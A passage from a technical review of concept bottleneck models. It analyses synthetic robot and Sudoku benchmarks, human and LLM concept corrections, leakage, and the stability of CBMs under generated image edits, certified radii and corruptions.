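| CBM, true list | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| CBM, incomplete list | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Ordinary network | 88% | cannot be corrected |

Skirzyński and colleagues judge a CBM for decision support by its *gain*, which is its accuracy after correction minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. The gain is 4 points with the true concept list and −2 points with the incomplete one. With the incomplete list, a person could check every concept and still get less accurate answers than the ordinary network gives without help.

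Under "full correction", a person corrects only the robots that the program selects. The program uses the detector's probabilities to estimate how likely a correction is to change a robot's predicted type, and requests one only if the estimate exceeds 0.2. If the detector gives knees a probability of 0.5 and the predicted type depends on them, the estimate is 0.5 and the program requests a correction. If the detector is confident but wrong, giving a probability of 0.02 to knees that are present, the program may never request one.

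Correcting concept predictions can't supply a concept that is missing from the list. For example, suppose one robot has pointy three-sided feet and another has flat L-shaped feet, and neither shape appeared in training. Even a perfect expert would mark all six foot concepts false for both. If the robots' other parts match, the label predictor receives the same concept values for both and must give the same answer, even though pointy feet add 8 to the score. Under the published rule, switching between flat and pointy feet changes the more likely robot type for 47% of the combinations of other parts.

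#### Tracing the error to its source

The rule is also enough to calculate how accurate a model could be with a given set of concepts. The calculated figures here assume that the two versions of every other part are equally common and occur independently.

| What the label predictor knows | Calculated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| The true list, all correct | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| The true list, with knees guessed at random | 84.4% | 84.5% |
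| The incomplete list, all correct | 86.8% | 85.7% |

After full correction, each CBM comes within about a point of the best result possible with its concept list. The incomplete list lowers the result by 6.2 points in theory and 6.3 in the experiment, so the missing foot types explain almost all of the difference. Most of the remaining error with the true list comes from the elbows, which affect the score but aren't on the list.

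The figure before correction is what we would expect from a CBM that guesses knees at random and detects everything else perfectly. Other combinations of errors could produce the same figure, but an earlier version of the paper reported an accuracy of about 50% for the knee detector, which makes this explanation likely.

It also makes the benefit of correction look less impressive. A model that ignored the knees could reach 91.3%. The CBM scores only 84.5% because its label predictor learned from true concept values and relies on knee predictions that are no better than guesses. Most of the 7.5 points gained from correction therefore come from undoing this damage, and only a small part from knowing about the knees. *Sequential* training, in which the label predictor learns from the detector's actual outputs, might have avoided much of the problem without a person's help.

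This calculation is impossible for photographs because nobody knows the rule. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. That limit is 86.8% for the incomplete list, and the ordinary network's accuracy of 88% is above it. A CBM with this list could therefore match the network only by passing on information that the concepts don't represent.

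A missing concept can also make a model harder to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga compared several leaky models on CUB with a complete and an incomplete concept list. Correcting some of the models improved their accuracy only when the list was complete. One of these, a CEM trained without random interventions, barely improved even then.

One possible remedy is to give the model an extra channel for information the concept list omits. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models the concepts and this channel jointly, so correcting a concept also updates related information in the channel. This could help with foot types absent from the training data, but only if what the channel learned about foot shape also applies to them.

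### Why the other designs fail too

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a CEM, a ProbCBM and an energy-based CBM (ECBM). ProbCBM represents each concept by a range of possible vectors, which lets it express uncertainty. ECBM learns to score how well an image, its concepts and its class fit together. All three did worse after correction with the incomplete list than with the true one, but for different reasons.

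The CEM's vectors do encode the shape of unfamiliar feet. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell pointy feet from flat ones, using the CEM's vectors for the six known foot types on robots whose feet were of other types. It was at least 99.4% accurate in all four runs. A classifier trained on familiar feet and applied to unfamiliar ones was between 30% and 90% accurate. The CEM therefore encodes shape differently for unfamiliar feet, and its label predictor makes little use of that information. Before any correction, the CEM classified 90–91% of robots with familiar feet correctly, and 71–83% of those with unfamiliar feet.

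ECBM uses the same encoding of the image to predict both the concepts and the class. When Skirzyński and colleagues switched off its concept training, its accuracy before correction rose in every run, from 72–78% to 79–86%. Learning the incomplete list of concepts had evidently displaced information useful for predicting the class.

Correcting concepts to their true values lowered ProbCBM's accuracy by 6.7 points on the robots that received corrections. ProbCBM had the highest leakage of the four models, and a correction discards any extra information in a concept's vector by replacing it with a standard vector for "present" or "absent". But leakage can't fully explain the drop, because the CEM's leakage was almost as high (0.098 against 0.108, measured in a single run) and its accuracy still rose by 9.3 points.

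A second experiment shows what else may be wrong with ProbCBM. It uses a simpler rule: a robot is almost always a Drent if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, and almost always a Glorp otherwise. Only one robot in eight is a Drent, so always answering "Glorp" gives 87.5% accuracy. This resembles medical tasks in which the disease is rare and the expert's corrections have to catch it. These are the results with the true list and perfect corrections, averaged over four runs:

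| | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CEM | 86.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| ECBM | 86.9% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 93.7% |

Before correction, ProbCBM looks best because it classifies every robot as a Glorp. The first corrections hardly help, which Skirzyński and colleagues attribute to how the model learns its standard vectors for "present" and "absent". It fits them to its concept detector, which was no better than chance on two of the three concepts that matter. The two vectors therefore came out nearly the same, and replacing one with the other barely changed the label predictor's input. The CEM avoids this because it trains with random interventions, and the class error pushes its two vectors apart even when the detector can't identify the concept.

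ECBM's class predictions get worse when interventions begin, then improve as more concepts are corrected. Until someone intervenes, ECBM predicts the class from the image. After an intervention, it uses its predicted concepts instead, and most of these are still uncorrected.

### Who answers, and about which concept

Perfect corrections are unrealistic, so Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who is right 80% of the time. In another test, they asked a large language model (LLM), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to judge the concepts from larger, 224-pixel images. The simulated expert and the LLM were about equally accurate on average, but they did not help the CBM equally.

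| Who corrects the true list | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| LLM | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| LLM, with the expert's answers about knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with the LLM's answers about knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

Without any corrections, the CBM scored 84.5%, so the LLM's corrections made it slightly worse. Swapping only the answers about knees swapped the results almost exactly, while swapping the answers about any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The LLM was right about knees half the time, no better than chance. The detector couldn't identify the knees either, so the CBM needed help with them. An intervener's average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its answers are on the concepts where the CBM needs help.

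The rule gives roughly the same numbers. If the knees are the only uncertain concept, an expert with 80% accuracy should raise the CBM to 89.6%, and an intervener who guesses should leave it at 84.4%.

The expert's help also becomes less useful as the number of corrections grows. On concepts that the detector already gets right more than 80% of the time, an expert who is 80% accurate introduces more errors than they remove. A system that asked the expert about every concept would waste effort and lose accuracy.

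#### Forcing the model to ignore knees

People who build CBMs sometimes fix a weight in the label predictor to match what they believe about the task. For example, a doctor might insist that a certain finding never counts towards a diagnosis. The earlier version of the paper tested a mistaken constraint by setting the weight for knees to zero under the three-feature rule.

Training accuracy barely moved, from 88% to 88.1%, so an ordinary check would not have revealed a problem. But with up to three corrections, the gain over the ordinary network fell from 10.2 points to −0.3 with the true list, and from 6.9 to −8 with a list of foot subtypes. The drop with the true list follows from the rule. Robots with open mouths and flat feet are Drents if they have knees and Glorps if they don't, so a model that ignores knees can't tell them apart or exceed 87.5% accuracy, whatever anyone corrects. The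 size of the drop with foot subtypes is less certain, because the paper's main results table implies a gain of 3.7 points, not 6.9, before the constraint.

The constraint looked harmless because the detector's output for knees was no better than a guess. Ignoring that output did no harm until a person replaced it with the right answer.

### When a machine chooses the concepts

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, and many newer CBMs use other models to do it. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a *label-free CBM* on the robots, which uses CLIP to score how well each concept's name fits the image. They kept the incomplete list of concepts in one version, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the list in another, and took the concepts from a general vocabulary in the third.

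Correcting these concepts lowered accuracy. In the experiment with few Drents, one perfect correction per robot reduced the CBM's accuracy from 87.5% to 57.6% when Gemini had written the concept list. To find out why true information did so much harm, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the same robots and concepts, but gave each model its own answer, rounded to "present" or "absent". The model's answer stays the same in this control, so any effect must come from replacing the original output with a rounded one.

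The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received corrections under the main rule:

| | True list: own answers | True list: true answers | Gemini's list: own answers | Gemini's list: true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | −17.1 | −15.3 |
| ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | −42.3 | −42.9 |

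On Gemini's list, replacing the model's output with the true answer did about as much damage as replacing it with the model's own answer, so the harm comes from the replacement itself. The label-free CBM starts with a graded score for each concept, and a correction moves that score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores. The graded score probably carried other information about the robot, which the correction removes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* likewise explains that corrections can harm a leaky model because a person's edit contains only what the concept means.

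For each list, subtracting the first column from the second gives the gain due to the answers being correct. On the true list, this gain is 25 points for the CBM and 34 for the CEM. On Gemini's list, it is between −0.6 and 1.8 points for the four models, so the correct values for these concepts provide almost no information about the type, and better answers from a more careful expert wouldn't help.

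The machine-labelled version of the incomplete list is a little different because it includes several concepts that determine the type. On this version, the CBM lost 11.3 points with its own concept predictions and 14.7 with the true concept values. One likely reason for the larger loss is that the machine's labels were often wrong. If a label predictor is trained on "has knees" scores that don't match whether knees are present, it learns to use that concept incorrectly, and the true values then make its predictions worse.

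Skirzyński and colleagues got a broadly similar contrast between hand-labelled and machine-labelled concepts on two sets of real photographs.

### Sudoku and the cost of a single mistake

The second generator draws filled-in Sudoku boards, and the task is to decide whether a board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and three-by-three block, and each is true if its group contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The labelling rule is a logical AND, so a board is valid only if all 27 concepts are true.

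The program makes a valid board by giving every possible placement of a digit a random value, then finding the set of placements with the best total that obeys the rules of Sudoku. It makes an invalid board by applying up to nine changes to a valid one, such as swapping entries or repeating a digit in a row. It then draws the board with some printed digits, some handwritten ones and small pencil marks in about a fifth of the cells. Each dataset had 1,000 boards, half of them valid, split into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.

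A mistake on one concept is enough to reject a valid board. If each concept is wrong with probability ε and the errors are independent, the chance that a board has at least one wrong concept is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷.

This is 24% at ε = 0.01 and 56% at ε = 0.03, so a detector that is right 97% of the time makes a mistake on more than half of the boards.

The observed figures are lower than the formula predicts. Skirzyński and colleagues drew the boards at two resolutions, with cells 50 or 10 pixels wide:

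| | 50 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts correct | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with a wrong concept, by the formula | 50% | 89% |
| Boards with a wrong concept, observed | 25.4% | 58.7% |

The formula fails because the errors aren't independent. The model first classifies the 81 digits, then uses them to determine whether each constraint is met. Each digit belongs to a row, a column and a block, so one misread digit can cause errors in three concepts at once. The errors are therefore concentrated on fewer boards than independent errors would be.

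Applying the same formula to digits works much better. The model misread 0.3% of the digits at 50 pixels and 1.1% at 10 pixels. If those errors are independent, the share of boards with a misread digit should be

1 − 0.997⁸¹ ≈ 22% and 1 − 0.989⁸¹ ≈ 59%,

close to the observed 25.4% and 58.7%. Average concept accuracy can thus be a poor guide to how often the final answer is at risk, even when the labelling rule is known exactly. It also matters which concepts fail together.

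#### Deciding when to ask

In an automated system, the model *abstains* and passes the board to a person when its predicted probability that the board is valid lies between a threshold τ and 1 − τ. *Coverage* is the share of boards the model decides itself, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those boards. Skirzyński and colleagues used the validation boards to choose a τ that gives a selective accuracy of 99%.

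With an ordinary classifier, a person has to check a deferred board completely. With a CBM, the person can check one constraint at a time, starting with the one most likely to change the result, and stop as soon as the model is sure enough. *WorkSaved* takes this effort into account:

WorkSaved = coverage − average share of concepts that a person checks.

Suppose someone checks 9 of the 27 constraints on 30 of 100 boards, and the model then settles 90 of the 100. The average share of constraints checked is 0.30 × 9/27 = 0.10, so WorkSaved is 80%.

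| WorkSaved | 50 pixels: no checks | up to 3 | up to 27 | 10 pixels: no checks | up to 3 | up to 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| ECBM | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

A few checks help every design, but more are not always better. At 10 pixels, unlimited checks raised ProbCBM's coverage from 39.6% to 66.3%, but WorkSaved fell because people had to check so many constraints. The CBM saved the most work with a limit of three checks per deferred board at 50 pixels and eight at 10 pixels. A user could find nearly the same limit by testing several limits on the validation boards.

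Even with all 27 concepts set to their true values, the CBM still abstained on 41.6% of the boards that it had deferred at 50 pixels. The detector can't be at fault, because it no longer affects the prediction. The label predictor had not properly learned the AND rule. It gave boards with two violated constraints an average probability of 0.89 of being valid, although a single violation makes a board invalid.

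The obvious repair is to write the AND rule into the model instead of learning it, so that 27 correct concept predictions would give the correct label for any board. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this repair against a different fault, wrong training labels. When they flipped 30% of the labels, a CBM with a learned label predictor lost about 5 points of accuracy and an ordinary network lost about 20. A CBM with the rule built in lost no accuracy, because its concept detectors were trained without those labels. This repair only works for tasks where people can write the rule down, such as checking a form.

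### Why the results don't rank the models

The order of the designs in the Sudoku table changes with the settings, so the table is a poor basis for choosing one. At 10 pixels without checks, ECBM saves the least work when the accuracy target is 99% but the most when it is 95%, with 84.3% against 77.4% for the CBM. Most of the gaps are also small compared with the spread between runs. At the 99% target, the standard errors for the CEM and ECBM are around 10 points. With 200 validation boards, that target allows at most two mistakes, so one extra mistake can move the threshold a long way. In two of ECBM's ten runs, no threshold reached the target, so coverage for those runs counted as zero.

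The paper's results changed between versions, which is another reason for caution. In the earlier version, which used cells 18 pixels wide and a 95% target, ProbCBM settled 78% of hard-to-read boards without help, against 44–50% for the other designs. Skirzyński and colleagues called it the better choice when concepts are hard to detect, and their explanation, that it handles uncertainty well, sounded convincing. In the November version, with cells 10 pixels wide and the same target, ProbCBM comes third of four.

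The causal findings are more reliable because they depend on comparisons within one design. Each comparison changes one thing and leaves the model as it was, whether by swapping the answers about knees, giving a model its own answers or setting every Sudoku concept to its true value. Skirzyński and colleagues present the benchmarks as a way to diagnose models, not to rank them. They warn that accuracy and savings may be lower on real data, that the benchmarks test only some of the mechanisms that matter, and that a good result is not evidence that a model is safe to use.

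The choice of rule also favours some models. The robot score is a weighted sum passed through a logistic function, the same form as the standard CBM's label predictor. This helps explain why the corrected CBM comes so close to the theoretical limit. A rule in which features interact could produce different results.

Neither generator tests grounding the way SUB does. The robots' parts vary almost independently, so a detector gains little by inferring one part from another. The Sudoku detectors receive digits that another network has already classified. A design could do well on both tasks and still predict a blue crown for a Blue Jay whose crown is grey.

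## Does a concept bottleneck make classification more or less stable when images change?

Early studies reached different results. Two found that CBMs kept their accuracy better than ordinary networks when the images changed, and a third found that CBMs' concept predictions were easily disrupted. These results can all be true because the studies changed the images in different ways and measured different outputs.

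### Three early results

Koh and colleagues tested the effect of changing backgrounds with TravelingBirds, a dataset that uses the cut-out birds mentioned at the start. During training, each CUB species has its own kind of background. All robins might appear against the sky, for example. The researchers then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, so a model that relied on the sky to recognise robins would misclassify them.

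| Model | Species correct on ordinary CUB | Species correct on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 37.3% |
| CBM, joint | 80.1% | 51.8% |
| CBM, sequential | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| CBM, independent | 76.0% | 51.8% |

The ordinary network scored 45 points lower on TravelingBirds, and the CBMs scored 24 to 28 points lower. Koh and colleagues suggest the CBMs dropped less because several species share each concept, so no concept is tied to a single background. They used only attributes that at least ten species have, so each concept appeared against at least ten kinds of place in training.

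This advantage in species accuracy doesn't show that the concepts were grounded. Concept accuracy on TravelingBirds was about 93%, but a model that copied species lists would also score 93% if the species it confused shared about 86% of their concepts (0.518 + 0.482 × 0.86 ≈ 0.93), the same overlap as in the earlier calculation for ordinary photographs.

Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes in the images. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports the warning with Waterbirds, a similar dataset in which landbirds and waterbirds appear on land or water backgrounds. CBMs relied on background concepts when their concept lists included them. Retraining a linear CBM with only bird concepts raised its performance on the worst groups by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

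In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) measured class accuracy after tiny pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. On CUB, the ordinary network did best on unchanged photographs and under the smallest changes. Under larger changes, a sequential CBM beat it by 10.7 points and a joint CBM beat it by 9.0. When the researchers added altered images to the training data, the ordinary network led by about 9 points instead.

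Rasheed and colleagues also argue mathematically that CBMs should be less sensitive, but they assume that the concept layer filters out irrelevant detail, which the experiments support only in some conditions. A pixel's effect on the class is its effect on the concepts multiplied by the concepts' effect on the class, and they expect the filtering to make this product small. However, nothing in the mathematics keeps either factor small, and the same product describes their ordinary network, which has the same layers.

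Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, examined the concept predictions instead and found that small deliberate changes to an image could flip them while the predicted class stayed the same. A person reading the concepts would then see a different explanation for the same answer, and class accuracy would not reveal the change. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits the 2022 paper with the first study of deliberate image changes aimed at a CBM's concepts as well as its classes.

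### A generator with an editable concept layer

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that findings like these seem to conflict because researchers use "robustness" to mean different things. Its test applies two kinds of change to the same generated images and compares a CBM with an ordinary network under each.

Zhang and colleagues use a trained image generator with an added concept layer, a design that Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*. The generator starts from a list of numbers, the *latent code* z. Partway through, an encoder converts the generator's internal features into a list of concepts. A decoder then converts the list back into features, and the remaining layers produce the image. Each concept has two numbers, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent".

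This allows two kinds of change:

- A *geometric* change adds a small random shift δ to the latent code, so z becomes z + δ. The length of δ is at most ε. Many features of the picture can change slightly at once.
- A *semantic* change picks τ concepts at random and swaps c⁺ and c⁻ for each. If "blue crown" was present, the generator should now draw the bird without one.

The two classifiers receive only the finished pictures. One is an ordinary ResNet-50 network, and the other is a *post-hoc CBM* built on the same network. A post-hoc CBM keeps the features of an already trained network, computes concept scores from them and learns to predict the class from those scores.

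Zhang and colleagues use three measures:

- *Prediction flip rate* (PFR) is the share of pictures for which the predicted class changes.
- *Concept flip rate* (CFR) is the average number of concepts that change state in the generator's concept layer. Despite its name, it is a count.
- *Decision function sensitivity* (DFS) is the average distance between the CBM's concept outputs before and after the change, ‖r(x) − r(x′)‖, where r(x) is the list of outputs for picture x and x′ is the changed picture.

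CFR describes the generator, so it is the same whichever classifier is tested. For semantic changes, it equals τ by design. Only DFS measures what happens to the CBM's own concept outputs.

### The results on birds and everyday classes

For CUB, the generator has 15 concepts. The table gives the results for all nine sizes of change:

| Change | Concepts changed (CFR) | PFR, ordinary network | PFR, CBM | DFS |
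|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 1.59 |
| ε = 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 4.08 |
| ε = 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
| τ = 1 | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| τ = 2 | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.57 |
| τ = 5 | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| τ = 10 | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

The CBM's prediction changed more often than the other model's in every row, but by at most 4.4 points. Both models are very unstable. Flipping one concept changed the predicted species in more than 40% of the pictures.

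Zhang and colleagues tested the gaps on five random subsets of 200 pictures. Individually, all nine gaps were statistically significant (p = 0.004 to 0.025). But with nine tests, one is fairly likely to look significant by chance, so they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. Only the five-concept flip stayed below the usual 0.05 limit, at p = 0.032. The other eight rose to between 0.073 and 0.098.

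The correction doesn't show that the other gaps are zero, and it would be odd for all nine to have the same sign if these two models didn't differ. But the nine results aren't independent, because they come from the same models and the same pool of pictures. The test also accounts only for which pictures were drawn from that pool, so it can't show whether a second CBM, trained from a different starting point, would behave the same way.

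The second dataset, RIVAL-10, has about 26,000 photographs from ten everyday classes, labelled with 18 attributes. Even the largest geometric change altered only 0.02% of predictions. Flipping ten attributes altered 6.2% of the ordinary network's predictions and 6.1% of the CBM's. The ten classes are so easy to tell apart that this version of the test can't show a difference between the models.

#### Which measure goes with unstable predictions?

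Zhang and colleagues found that PFR followed DFS more closely than it followed the number of changed concepts. On CUB, for example, a geometric change that flipped 3.15 concepts on average altered more predictions than a semantic change that flipped five. The geometric change probably affected parts of the bird that the 15 concepts don't cover.

In the CBM, DFS and PFR must be somewhat connected, because the class depends only on the concept outputs and can't change unless they do. DFS is also hard to compare across tasks, because whether a change in the concept outputs crosses a class boundary matters more than its size. On RIVAL-10, a DFS of 5.20 went with a PFR of 6.1%, while on CUB, a DFS of 1.28 went with a PFR of 31.4%.

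### Similar classes and longer concept lists

To make RIVAL-10 harder, Zhang and colleagues added classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A large language model chose some that resembled the original ten and some that didn't. The 18 concepts stayed the same. These are the flip rates at ε = 0.5, including a repeat with a different underlying network, DenseNet-161:

| Classes | Network | PFR, ordinary network | PFR, CBM |
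|---|---|---|---|
| 10 original + 5 similar | ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 original + 10 similar | ResNet-50 | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| 10 original + 10 dissimilar | ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 10 original + 10 similar | DenseNet-161 | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| 10 original + 10 dissimilar | DenseNet-161 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Both models are less stable when classes are similar, as one would expect when the boundaries between classes are close together. Zhang and colleagues suggest from the ResNet-50 results that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. The DenseNet-161 results seriously weaken this advice, because the CBM is the less stable model on the same 20 classes. The CBM also did slightly worse on CUB, which has many similar species.

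Zhang and colleagues then returned to the original ten classes and lengthened the concept list from 18 to 27 and 36, using concepts that a large language model suggested. When ten concepts flipped, the rates were:

| Concepts in the list | PFR, ordinary network | PFR, CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The CBM was slightly more stable with 27 concepts and slightly less stable with 36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the 27 concepts are redundant, so flipping them does little harm, while the longer list may include correlated concepts that disturb the model. But the gap with 27 concepts is 0.13 points, and the rates varied by almost a point between subsets of pictures, so the gap may be due to chance.

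The ordinary network has no concept list, yet its flip rate rose from 5.79% to 9.42% and then fell to 2.65%. The list also determines the generator's concept layer, so a new list changes the test pictures. Ten flips are also a smaller share of 36 concepts than of 18. To isolate the effect of the CBM's vocabulary, researchers would have to keep the generator's list fixed and change only the classifier's.

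### What a certified radius guarantees

Flip rates describe only the random changes that the researchers tried. A *certified radius* guarantees that the predicted class will stay the same for every change up to a certain size. The guarantee applies to a modified classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of the latent code, generates an image from each, classifies the images and returns the most common class. If one class is far more common than the others, a small shift in the original code can't change enough of the classifications to alter the result.

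Let σ be the typical size of the noise, p_A the winner's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's share. The radius is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For σ = 0.10, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.128.

Shifting the latent code by less than 0.128 in any direction cannot change the winning class. With a closer vote of 0.6 to 0.4, the radius would be only about 0.025. Zhang and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 1,000 noisy copies and use conservative bounds on them, so their guarantees hold with 95% confidence.

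On CUB with σ = 0.10, the average certified radius was 0.103 for the ordinary network and 0.092 for the CBM. The vote also matched the original prediction more often for the ordinary network (81.7% against 77.2%). Both results agree with the flip rates. On the original RIVAL-10 task, both models had a radius of 0.246, close to the maximum possible with 1,000 copies.

The same idea works for semantic changes if each concept flips at random with probability ρ, and the radius is then a number of concepts. On CUB with ρ = 0.10, the average radii were 0.002 and 0.001, so hardly any picture had a guarantee against even one flip. The vote still matched the original class for more than 95% of pictures. This is limited evidence of stability, because about 21% of the copies (0.9¹⁵) have no flipped concept, and these could win the vote if the other votes are spread over many species.

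Whether the CBM or the ordinary network ranks higher depends on the task, even when the measure stays the same. When ten similar classes were added to RIVAL-10, the CBM had the larger radius at ρ = 0.10 (0.913 against 0.829), but when the ten added classes were dissimilar, the ordinary network had the larger radius (0.957 against 0.904).

Zhang and colleagues also tested adversarial changes on CUB. The CBM resisted adversarial changes to the latent code better than the ordinary network did, although it was less stable than that network when the changes to the latent code were random. The CBM was more vulnerable to adversarial changes in the concept layer. Voting over noisy copies helped both models.

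They explain the second result by saying that a bottleneck gives an attacker a new place to interfere. This doesn't quite fit the experiment, because the altered concept layer is in the generator, and both classifiers receive only the images it generates. A more likely explanation is that the CBM is more sensitive to the visual features these concepts control.

### When a stable prediction is wrong

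PFR counts every change of class as an error, although changing enough of a bird's attributes may make the image show another species. Neither PFR nor certified radius measures accuracy, since a classifier that labels every image "Blue Jay" has a flip rate of zero and an unlimited certified radius.

The robot images from the previous section show that a classifier can be stable without being accurate. Switching between flat and pointy feet changes the more likely type for 47% of the combinations of other parts, so if all combinations are equally common, a perfect classifier should have a flip rate of 47% under this edit. A classifier that ignored the feet would have a flip rate of zero but would misclassify one image in nearly half of the pairs.

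No rule determines whether a generated bird still belongs to its original species after its concepts change. When five concepts flipped, the ordinary network changed its answer for 77.7% of pictures and the CBM for 80.1%. The CBM's rate would be about right if four-fifths of the altered birds no longer belonged to their original species, but both rates would be far too high if most still did. The smallest geometric change gives better evidence of a fault because it flipped only 0.4 concepts on average, so most of those birds should still belong to the same species. The CBM changed its answer 4 percentage points more often than the ordinary network on those pictures, and the extra changes are probably mistakes.

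The choice of test pictures makes the results less certain. Zhang and colleagues kept only generated pictures on which both classifiers initially agreed, and used the shared answer as the reference. This gives both models the same starting point, but the shared answer can be wrong. The selection also removes pictures on which the bottleneck had already changed the prediction, where the bottleneck may matter most.

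Using a post-hoc CBM probably also makes the gaps smaller, because the two classifiers share the same image features and differ only in how they map those features to a class. In the CBMs of Koh and colleagues, concept training shapes the features themselves, so the stability of these models could differ much more from an ordinary network's, in either direction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CBMs trained end to end may behave differently.

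The test also depends on which edits the generator can draw. CFR records changes in the concept layer, before the image is generated, so it would count a yellow crown that never appeared. Kulkarni and colleagues measure how often an edit takes effect, which they call steerability, and found that it tended to be worse for this design than for a simpler one they also tried. If an edit leaves the image almost unchanged, keeping the same class is correct and doesn't show how the model handles the new attribute. This could partly explain why flipping ten of RIVAL-10's 18 attributes had so little effect.

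### Damage that leaves the right answer unchanged

Fog and camera noise avoid the problem of changing the correct class, because a Blue Jay in fog is still a Blue Jay. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, a separate group, applied ten kinds of damage to real photographs, including blur, dead pixels and missing lines. They tested three CBMs built on CLIP and compared them with a linear classifier that uses the same CLIP features without a bottleneck. All the models learned from undamaged images. The figures for damaged images are averages at the middle of five levels of severity:

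| Model | CUB, clean | CUB, damaged | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 81.4% | 59.1% | 79.7% | 56.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 77.7% | 50.8% | 72.0% | 49.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.1% | 39.7% | 75.5% | 53.2% |
| DCBM | 75.8% | 35.1% | 69.8% | 45.1% |

DCBM takes its concepts from groups of similar image regions instead of from words. The classifier without a bottleneck was the most accurate throughout. On CUB, its accuracy also fell the least when the images changed, by 22 points compared with 27 to 41 for the CBMs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points for all four models, so the bottleneck lowered accuracy there without making the model noticeably less stable.

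The concepts changed more than the classes. At the highest severity, the top-scoring concept changed in 89–100% of CUB photographs, so a user would nearly always see a different leading reason. For DCBM, this is partly because the model divides each concept score by its usual spread, which is only about 0.00001 on ImageNet, so a tiny shift in the score becomes a large one.

Some concepts were much more stable than others. When Zhang, Prasse and colleagues kept only the most stable ones and retrained the label predictor on clean images, accuracy on damaged CUB photographs rose by 1.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the model. Keeping the same number of randomly selected concepts never helped. The choice of concepts seems to matter more than their number, which fits the mixed results for longer concept lists.

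Correcting the concepts can repair some of this damage. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) tested this on noisy images. When every concept was corrected, a plain CBM became as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because each correction replaces the detector's output with a fixed value and nothing from the noisy image remains. A CEM was still less accurate on noisy images, because its concept vectors still come from the noisy image. The paper proposes MixCEM, which gives each concept a fixed vector plus an image-specific part, and reduces the image-specific part when the concept prediction is uncertain, which happens more often on noisy images.

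## Do results on generated images hold for real photographs?

A result on generated images can support three claims about photographs: that a failure exists, that one model is better than another, or that the error will have a certain size. Each claim needs separate evidence. On SUB, Bader and colleagues found that an independently trained CBM detected 40.8% of changed attributes and missed 59.2%, while a jointly trained one detected 34.3%. Someone could reasonably expect CBMs to miss unusual attributes in photographs too, without expecting the same ranking of models or the same 59.2% miss rate.

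### What a failure can refute and a pass can't prove

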